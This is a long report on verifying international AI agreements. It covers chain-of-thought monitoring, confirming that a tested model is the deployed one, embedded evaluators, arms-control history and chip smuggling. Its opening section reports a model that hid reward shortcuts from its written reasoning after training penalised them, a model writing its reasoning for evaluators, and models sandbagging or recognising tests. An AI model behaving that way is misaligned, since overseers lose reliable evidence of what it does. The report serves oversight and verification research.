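Many current models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to offer inspectors a way around opacity, because they could read it if a model wrote that it was about to fail an attack on purpose. Apollo Research and the British institute both look for such remarks, although the institute had access to the full reasoning of only the Anthropic models, not GPT-5.

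However, the text is not a direct record of the computation that produces an answer, and training can change how well the two match. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake Google made in a training run. Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get the reward without doing the task as intended, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

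The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have overestimated how well the penalty worked. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Google could discover the mistake because it could compare the model's reasoning with what the model had done. Inspectors would need the same records, and would also need to know how the owner had trained the model. If they saw only the finished model, they could not tell whether its reasoning lacked warning signs because the model behaved well or because training had removed them.

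A model can also write its reasoning for an audience. When Apollo Research asked Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in a test, the model's reasoning included the greeting "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" and then discussed being honest in both its reasoning and its answer. This makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model does when nobody is reading, though it does not prove that the model was concealing anything.

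A model's written reasoning can still provide strong evidence of a violation, such as a detailed plan to mislead inspectors, which they can then investigate. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a perfect test would not help the rival if the state had submitted a different model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three requirements for a convincing evaluation. The inspectors must have the right model, the process must protect both sides' secrets, and the test must measure what it claims to.

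The first two requirements conflict. Inspectors could easily identify the model if the owner gave them the weights, but then they would have a copy of it. Inspectors also need to keep their questions secret, because an owner who knew them could prepare the model for the test.

Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code and shields it from the rest of the computer. The model's owner and the inspectors would first agree on a testing program. The owner would then load the encrypted weights, and the inspectors their encrypted questions. The program would run the test and release only the final results, so neither side would see the other's material.

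To show that it had tested the model it actually uses, the owner would run the model in the same kind of protected area when serving its customers or its army. The chips could report hashes of the code and weights both during testing and in use. If the hashes matched, inspectors would know that those chips were running the tested model. The hashes cover the code as well as the weights because the same weights can perform quite differently with other tools and instructions.

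Some recent AI chips already support a version of this method, known as confidential computing. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board shares their doubt. A state that could break into the protected area might steal the other side's questions or forge a report. Because it would own the chips and the building, it could work on them undisturbed.

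Experts disagree about whether better hardware could solve this. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic think hardware-based verification between states could be in production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. This disagreement suggests that a government should not sign an agreement now on the assumption that the hardware will arrive.

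The board also mentions neutral data centers, which the parties would build and guard together. Inspectors could run tests there without relying on chips under the owner's sole control. But the owner would have to bring some of its most valuable software into a building its rival had helped build. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" in a related discussion of rerunning a state's computations to check its records.

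Another of their ideas is for a mutually trusted AI system to carry out the evaluation and report only its conclusion. This could protect secrets while allowing a far more flexible test than a fixed list of questions. But the two sides would have to establish that the inspecting AI was reliable, and it would probably be as opaque as the model it was testing.

None of these methods would rule out the owner running a different model elsewhere. Matching reports cover only the chips that send them, and Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model. The owner would also need a new evaluation whenever it changed the model, unless both sides had already agreed which changes were harmless.

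### Assessors inside AI companies

Some companies have let assessors in because a finished model is hard to judge from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before its release is too late, since the company may already have used it internally for some time. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, and says the attack arose much earlier in development than the final tests. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

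The evaluator METR tried a form of wider access in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, and describes the work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further, announcing that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its findings. Anthropic said it could not publish all of its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It therefore wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

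The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require some redactions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. The plan the company announced on November 16 was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

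Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access, starting in early December 2026, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, records of earlier training and testing, and some of OpenAI's private evaluations. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also had to approve the staff who take part.

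Transluce controls its own report, although OpenAI can see it before publication and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which of its requests OpenAI refused. Transluce describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-level access.

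In a longer assignment, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether anyone would notice reasoning related to such attempts. This could help with the problem of models recognizing tests, since the assessors can compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in internal use. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits on its access.

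Critics think those limits are too tight. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to tell OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Von Arx values interviews with employees because they can point out what an assessor has missed.

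OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the voluntary program, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no settled standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake in a partnership may find it harder to publish unwelcome results.

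### Whether rival states could accept assessors

These programs show that outsiders can work inside a leading AI company without halting its business. They are weaker evidence that rival governments could do the same, because the companies chose the assessors and agreed to the terms. A government would want to pick its own inspectors and would not accept terms that let the company refuse their requests for more access.

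The inspected state would object even more strongly. Anthropic brought in METR partly to avoid disclosing information that hostile actors could use, and its government might regard a rival state's inspectors as such actors. With employee-like access, they could learn how the company trains its models, where its security is weak and which research it considers promising. Transparency would therefore put security at much greater risk than it does when the inspector is a nonprofit from the same country.

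States could instead rely on each other's domestic assessors. METR would examine American companies, a Chinese organization would examine Chinese ones, and both would publish their findings. States would give up little secrecy, and a state that wanted to cheat would have to deceive its assessors or persuade them to lie. But a rival could suspect the government of doing this, particularly if the government could also redact the reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that it can be hard to find an auditor whom all parties trust.

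Protecting whistleblowers could make domestic assessments more credible. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that these methods have strong precedents and can cover a wide range of claims. An engineer could reveal that the company had submitted a weaker model for testing, which might be very hard to detect from the results. The benefit depends on whether the engineer could safely speak to foreign inspectors, which some governments would treat as treason.

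A more acceptable form of foreign inspection would resemble the one at Votkinsk, where inspectors took measurements at the gate but never entered the factory. Inspectors would bring a set of tests to a protected computer, and only the scores would come out. Rival states might agree to this for particular models if they trusted the hardware. But the inspectors could not follow a model through training, compare its behavior in tests and in real use, or talk to the people who built it, and these are the main reasons for embedding assessors.

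States would probably find it easiest to allow such tests on models they had already released, because rivals can study much of those models' behavior anyway. A rival would learn more from testing models that a company or army keeps for its own use. OpenAI has let Transluce examine at least one such model, but does not allow it to publish what it finds.

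## Dual use: the failed anti-satellite talks and the wider arms control record

Even if inspectors could establish exactly what a model can do, they might not learn what its owner uses it for. A model that plans a supermarket's deliveries can also plan an army's supplies. But dual use alone does not rule out verification. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, and states have still managed to limit warships, missiles and nuclear material.

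In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to identify which kinds of dual use prevent agreements. They argue that the tradeoff between transparency and security, which Vaynman had already described with Andrew Coe, depends partly on the technology's distinguishability and integration.

### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how manufacturers develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. A battleship scores high because it has large guns and heavy armor, and because shipyards build it differently from a cargo ship. Many military drones score low because they look just like civilian ones. A rival has to monitor a low-scoring technology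 more closely because it can see a violation and mistake it for civilian use.

The study defines integration as how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It assesses integration by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technology spreads. The more integrated a technology is, the more harm an inspection can do. Suppose two states banned armed drones and inspected each other's civilian drone factories. Each state's inspectors would also learn how many other drones the rival could build in a war, which factories to bomb, and perhaps how a company designs its power systems.

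States can manage either problem on its own. They can allow close inspection of a technology if the visit reveals little else, and they can do without inspections if satellites are enough to spot a violation. The worst case is a technology that needs close inspection and is so widely used that inspectors would learn too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". The table shows what they predict for each combination and how they sorted 29 historical episodes.

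| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Best prospects, with few obstacles to monitoring | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites |
| Low | Low | Narrow agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear technology, early biotechnology |
| High | High | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
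| Low | High | Almost no agreements | 5 | Satellites after 1970, cyber weapons, recent drones |

Outer space is an especially useful case because the technology moved from the best category to the worst in just over a decade, while the two main rivals stayed the same.

### Satellites before 1970

Early satellites did only a few jobs, and observers could usually tell which job each one did. Spy satellites tended to fly over the poles, because the Earth's rotation brought a new strip of ground into view on each pass. For safety reasons, the United States launched them from Vandenberg in California, while many civilian missions left from Cape Kennedy in Florida. The first Soviet spy satellite, Zenit, used the same capsule that carried animals and later people into orbit, but engineers had to redesign it to hold the cameras steady. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst wrote that anyone who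 knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft from public information.

Civilian satellites were also slow to convert. A weather satellite on a fixed orbit could not readily become a spy satellite, let alone a weapon. Integration was low because satellites were expensive and specialized. The American CORONA spy satellites, for example, cost $850 million in total and were used mostly to watch Soviet nuclear forces.

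In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It does not provide for inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American officials considered inspecting launches but concluded that their own intelligence services could detect any large deployment. The officials also worried that the Soviet Union would respond by demanding to inspect launches of American spy satellites.

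The treaty fits the theory, but it was also easy to keep. Ground-based missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply and effectively than satellites could, so neither side had much to gain from cheating.

### Craft that could repair a satellite or destroy it

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began launching space stations, and the United States developed the Space Shuttle. Craft like these had to approach other objects in orbit and dock with them. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Some Soviet analysts feared that the Shuttle might drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The same difficulty affects efforts to clean up space today. In 2018 the British spacecraft RemoveDEBRIS tested a net and a small harpoon for catching debris, and similar equipment could attack a working satellite.

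Armies also came to use satellites to navigate and guide weapons, and companies used them for communications, shipping and surveying. Inspectors who examined a satellite might then learn about much more than nuclear forces.

In 1978 the Carter administration opened talks with the Soviet Union on limiting anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Americans replied that they would not use it against satellites, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to verify this. The Americans also suspected the Soviet Union of hiding anti-satellite weapons on its own satellites. The State Department's historians cite the Shuttle and disputes over how to define an anti-satellite capability as reasons the talks made little progress. The talks stopped in 1979 without an agreement.

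Vaynman and Volpe count a second failure in 1981 and 1982, but their appendix describes Soviet proposals for treaties against weapons in orbit, which the United States turned down, citing verification. *ASAT Arms Control*, a congressional history from 1985, also refers to only one previous attempt by the two countries to conclude a treaty further limiting anti-satellite weapons.

In a report to Congress, Reagan (1984) argued that the United States could not verify a comprehensive ban from a distance because some spacecraft built for other missions could also destroy satellites. Inspections might help, but Soviet inspectors would need access to American space systems. The report called this "an unacceptable risk" to secret information and added that it could harm civilian uses of space. The administration had therefore raised both problems that Vaynman and Volpe later described.

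The two countries tried again between 1987 and 1989. American officials insisted that an agreement would need on-site inspections, but would not accept the security risks of allowing them. In the same period, the two governments agreed to detailed inspections of missiles under the INF Treaty and worked toward more under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. In June 1979, while the first anti-satellite talks were stalling, they had also signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles. These comparisons are the best evidence for the theory, because general hostility between Washington and Moscow cannot explain why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons.

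### Other reasons the talks failed

Governments can want different things for different weapons, even when relations between them are the same. The Soviet Union had a working anti-satellite weapon and the United States did not. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that Carter's officials asked for a study of two options: accepting a treaty that left the Soviet Union ahead, or letting both countries continue testing until they were more equal. The officials also acknowledged that existing intelligence methods would have trouble verifying a treaty.

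President Ronald Reagan chose to catch up, and in July 1982 his administration announced that it would develop an anti-satellite weapon and aim to deploy it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program*. When Congress later suspended tests of the weapon against objects in space, Reagan asked for relief, according to a White House statement kept by the American Presidency Project.

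A government that wants to build a weapon has a reason to emphasize how hard a ban would be to verify. Drawing on a history by Nancy Gallagher, Daley describes this in the debate over banning nuclear tests. A country could muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban made the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and argued that any remaining risk was too high.

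Higher stakes could also make the same uncertainty less acceptable. According to a Reagan-era statement in the CIA's archive, the United States and its allies relied on only a few satellites for their security, so even a small violation could do disproportionate damage. The administration would have wanted strong verification for that reason even if weapons had been fairly easy to recognize.

Not everyone in the Carter administration thought that verification ruled out a deal. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Cyrus Vance suggested that the two countries might reach a first agreement at their coming summit if the Soviet Union responded early to an American proposal for a one-year ban on tests. He reported that the Soviet side was especially concerned about whose satellites the agreement would protect. Better monitoring would not have settled that dispute over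 the agreement's scope.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that technology affects whether states agree, separately from politics, without claiming that it determines the outcome. The anti-satellite record supports their argument, but it does not show that the talks would have succeeded if the spacecraft had been easier to tell apart.

### Why states opened their nuclear plants

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs, and a weapons program can look like a peaceful one until its last stages. American officials had understood this since the 1950s. In 1968 the State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programs would be closest to a bomb.

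Countries use nuclear technology for few purposes and usually keep it apart from other activities. An inspector at an enrichment plant may learn how quickly the country could make a bomb, but very little about its tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states could accept the inspections that support the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA accounts for their nuclear material.

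In discussions with the United States in 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage in nuclear technology, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of the country's defenses. They also saw an advantage in inspections. Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

The earlier case of Germany after the First World War shows how much inspection a more integrated technology can require. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, and Allied inspectors had to check thousands of factories, many of which had machines that could make both weapons and civilian goods. One company, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under cover of developing railway equipment. The inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning. Germany accepted this because it had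 lost the war, whereas the United States or China could refuse.

### What the 29 episodes can prove

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, such as ships and aircraft. When a technology's properties had changed, they split its history into periods, which gave 29 episodes in total. For each episode, they wrote a case study, rated the two properties as high or low, and examined any attempts at arms control. They also checked the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 to make sure their list included every weapon that states had limited.

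The ratings are qualitative. The authors had no formula for combining, for example, a low rating for appearance with a high one for speed of conversion, so they decided which mattered more in each case, knowing how the negotiations had ended. Others can check the ratings because the rules and case studies are published, but the results would be more convincing if independent researchers had rated the technologies without knowing the outcomes.

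Most of the episodes involve technologies that are widely used but easy to distinguish, and in these cases states often avoided inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections because intelligence services could recognize a warship under construction. When states did need inspectors, they restricted their access. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the end date of the INF inspections to both governments' fear that long-term visitors would study other weapons and factories.

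The five episodes in the dead zone are motor vehicles, cyber weapons since 1969, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but its drafters deliberately left out verification. The Soviet Union would have found inspections too intrusive, and inspectors would have had to cover a growing number of laboratories and companies.

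The United States accepted the convention partly because it saw little military use for biological weapons and had already decided to end its own program. American officials expected the Soviet Union to have little reason to cheat, but it invested heavily in biological weapons in violation of the treaty, and other countries had difficulty detecting this. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that having no treaty might have been better.

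Negotiators later tried and failed to add a verification protocol. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant housing it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley also attributes the failure to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

One weakness in Vaynman and Volpe's study is that it gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical ratings, yet placed biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the cases where inspections are possible. Both technologies have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are little integrated in the armed forces and highly integrated in the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe separated them by looking at whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in the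 debates over each treaty. Biotechnology companies resisted inspections, while chemical companies eventually accepted them, partly because governments already regulated the chemical industry heavily and it had fewer new secrets to protect.

This explanation is plausible, but it classifies cases using evidence from the same negotiations whose outcomes it is meant to explain. Treating chemical technology like biotechnology would have put the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with intrusive inspections, in the dead zone. Highly integrated civilian technology can therefore be open to inspection if its industry has reasons to cooperate.

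### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude their study by predicting that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI because any signs of its purpose will lie inside opaque software, so a rival would need access to that software to tell the two apart. But armed forces and companies will use AI so widely that even a limited look at an algorithm could reveal something about other weapons or products, so governments would refuse access even if they wanted an agreement.

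AI was not one of the 24 technologies, so this is an extrapolation. The study reasonably left out technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, such as electricity, and AI largely belongs with these. States had little to gain from limiting electricity or semiconductors and have hardly ever tried, so counting the absence of treaties as a failure of verification would have exaggerated the support for the theory. For the same reason, that absence is weak evidence about AI, which some governments may want to limit.

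The appendix briefly rates some of the excluded technologies, and it puts semiconductors and high-performance computers in the same category as the dead zone, with low distinguishability and high integration. This is a problem for proposals to verify AI agreements by monitoring chips, because counting chips does not show whether they are used for civilian or military work.

Semiconductors are a broad category, however, and other scholars have rated the parts of AI separately. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written at OpenAI, rates algorithms as very hard to distinguish, training data as hard, and compute as slightly easier. It gives software in use a medium rating for distinguishability and military hardware a high one. Fine-tuning data reveals more about a model's purpose than the general text used for pretraining.

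Hickey illustrates the value of specialized hardware with Aegis, an American missile defense system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported deploying it in the Black Sea, because it could help against Iranian missiles but would do little against Russian ones. Russia could infer a narrow purpose from the system's limits. A general AI model has fewer such limits, so a state that deploys one will find it harder to show that its purpose is narrow. Hickey's ratings are also one author's judgments, but they suggest that some parts of an AI system would be more useful to inspect than others.

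Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to monitor. The clusters are big industrial sites that depend on a concentrated supply chain, but the same cluster may do both civilian and military work. On this view, AI has some of the features that made missiles easier to monitor, so the prediction of insurmountable obstacles is too strong, at least for training large models.

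Distinguishability matters most when a treaty bans military uses but allows civilian ones. If states instead limited all training runs above a certain size, inspectors would not need to know whether a run was for medicine or war. But states would give up some civilian benefits, and inspections could still expose secrets because AI is so widely used.

Better monitoring tools might reduce the exposure. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an earlier article by Vaynman, argues that states can accept closer monitoring if they have "demonstrable control" over what the other side collects. Nuclear warhead researchers, for example, have looked for ways to confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their design. The inspected state would need proof that the equipment collected nothing else, and the inspecting state might have to reveal how the equipment worked. If engineers could build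 something similar for AI chips, high integration would be less of an obstacle.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, uses distinguishability to explain why the two countries are competing over AI. If Kot is right, the property that makes an agreement hard to verify also helps drive the race the agreement would be meant to restrain.

### Limiting what states do with AI

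Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to regulate behavior instead of possession. Other countries could then watch for the effects of an action without inspecting the technology behind it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which an enemy would probably notice. It did not ban their production and had no system for verifying compliance. The one-year test ban that Vance supported would also have restricted behavior.

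The approach works only if outsiders can see the action, so it couldn't verify a requirement that a person approve each drone strike. A ban on using AI to attack electricity grids seems easier to verify because everyone would notice a blackout, though investigators would still have to work out who caused it and whether AI was involved. Hickey notes that attackers can often carry out cyber operations covertly, so the victim may not identify the threat or its motive until afterward.

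Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. They think this risk may be tolerable because the alternative may be no agreement at all. Accepting the risk is reasonable for a minor incident at sea. But if a single attack could disable a country's defenses, a rule on behavior would not meet Nitze's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond.

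### Making military AI look different

Vaynman and Volpe returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They remain pessimistic about controlling AI itself and reject an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. But they now put more emphasis on governments' ability to change how distinguishable a technology is.

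Their main example is the long-range rocket. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, both countries kept many missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large pads above ground. This difference let negotiators limit missiles without inspections. Military planners had chosen silos to protect the missiles from attack, but the silos also made the missiles easier to tell apart from space rockets.

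For AI, the 2025 chapter proposes a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in military AI, run it on special chips or separate networks, and require it to keep records that people can understand. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules.

The chapter argues that companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. American chemical companies had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year.

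A watermark would identify a system as military, but a missing one would not prove that the system was civilian, because a state could cheat by using an unmarked commercial model in a command center. Silos were a more reliable sign because a country that moved its missiles back to open launch pads would have made them easier to destroy. Such rules are therefore most likely to work where armed forces already have their own reasons to make their systems different from civilian ones.

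Separate chips and networks might meet that condition. Hickey expects many military systems to use older chips, because durability and security matter more than speed on a battlefield. But intelligence analysis and weapons research could run on the same chips as civilian work, and a state would gain less from keeping those uses separate.

Vaynman and Volpe also set conditions for a possible cartel. The first country to build much more capable AI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals, and hiding military AI must not bring a large or lasting advantage. The rules must not reveal companies' secrets in ways that weaken a member's wider position. The chapter assumes that the leading powers will reach major advances at about the same time. A government that expected to get far ahead would have a strong incentive to cheat, even if its military AI was easy to recognize when the agreement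 began.

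## Diffuse development: tracking chips, cloud customers and developers

Unlike the missiles at Votkinsk, AI chips do not all pass through one gate that inspectors could watch. An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes. Another American company builds it into a server, a firm in Singapore buys the server and installs it in Malaysia, and a Chinese developer then rents it over the internet. The companies answer to different governments, and each knows only part of the chip's history.

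### The actors and their records

The table lists the main actors that an inspectorate might have to deal with.

| Actor | What its records could show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | How many chips of each type left the factory | Where the chips went after several resales |
| Server makers and resellers | Who ordered and received each server | Whether the buyer was acting for someone else |
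| Data center owners | Which chips are in the building and how much power they draw | What tenants compute on them |
| Cloud providers | Which account rented how many chips, and when | Who is behind the account and what else they rent |
| AI laboratories | Which models they trained, and how | Runs they chose not to record |
| Universities | Purchases and research projects | How a supplier obtained the chips |
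| Armed forces | Military chips and their uses | Most of this, because it is secret |
| Individuals adapting public models | Very little | Who they are and what they have changed |

Evidence is most likely to go missing when one actor hands over to another. A server maker can prove that it delivered 1,000 servers to a warehouse, and a data center can prove that it never received them, but neither necessarily knows what happened in between. If they are in different countries, an inspector needs both governments' help to compare their records. The United States has already had to ask for such help. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025).

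A long chain also creates more witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the value of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A scheme that involves brokers, shippers and warehouse staff in several countries is harder to keep secret than one inside a single laboratory.

### Following chips under US export controls

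American export controls are the best available test of how well outsiders can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Officials who enforce the controls have to find out whether the chips are where the buyer says they are, as treaty inspectors would, although China never agreed to the controls.

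In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers made by Super Micro Computer, a US company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, two of them worked for the manufacturer. They allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and to pose as the final user. Prosecutors say the company had many of the servers repackaged and sent on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

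The manufacturer and the US Department of Commerce both checked on the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for these visits by setting out thousands of non-working replicas with labels and serial numbers. Inspectors have to test the object itself and not just read its label, as with dummy fuel at a nuclear plant.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the case. They accuse him of using his companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). These are still allegations. Of the three people named in the new indictment, one is awaiting trial and two are at large.

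Megaspeed had already attracted attention because of a gap in its numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found servers equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

As in a nuclear plant's material accounts, a shortfall does not show where the missing items went. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of these chips had reached China. Megaspeed's owners are also hard to identify. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

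Other cases are smaller. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found about $13 million worth of AI chips in 72 servers listed in the paperwork as ordinary computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner whom American authorities accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

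Public records show the routes chips take more clearly than the number of chips shipped. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are much smaller than those in the Super Micro case, and C4ADS thinks they almost certainly understate the true volume.

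Customs statistics suggest much larger flows. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that only pass through a port.

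### Estimates of the missing chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 "H100-equivalents" to China by the end of 2025, and it is 90 percent confident that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used for training in 2023 and 2024. Newer chips count for more, with a B200 worth about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's figures.

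The researchers combined two estimates to get this figure. For one, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

The size of the increase is mostly a guess. The researchers assumed that journalists and officials had discovered about a quarter of the smuggling, but that the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Each discovered chip could therefore represent between 1.25 and 10 smuggled ones. The researchers based the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling.

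For the other estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in the market inside China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After similar calculations for 2025 and an adjustment for chips that bypass these sellers, they arrived at a median of about 700,000 chips. The two estimates are fairly close, but they draw on some of the same cases.

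Epoch AI also compared its results with two earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

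The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on the figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method to estimate the Chinese market. Part of the CNAS evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

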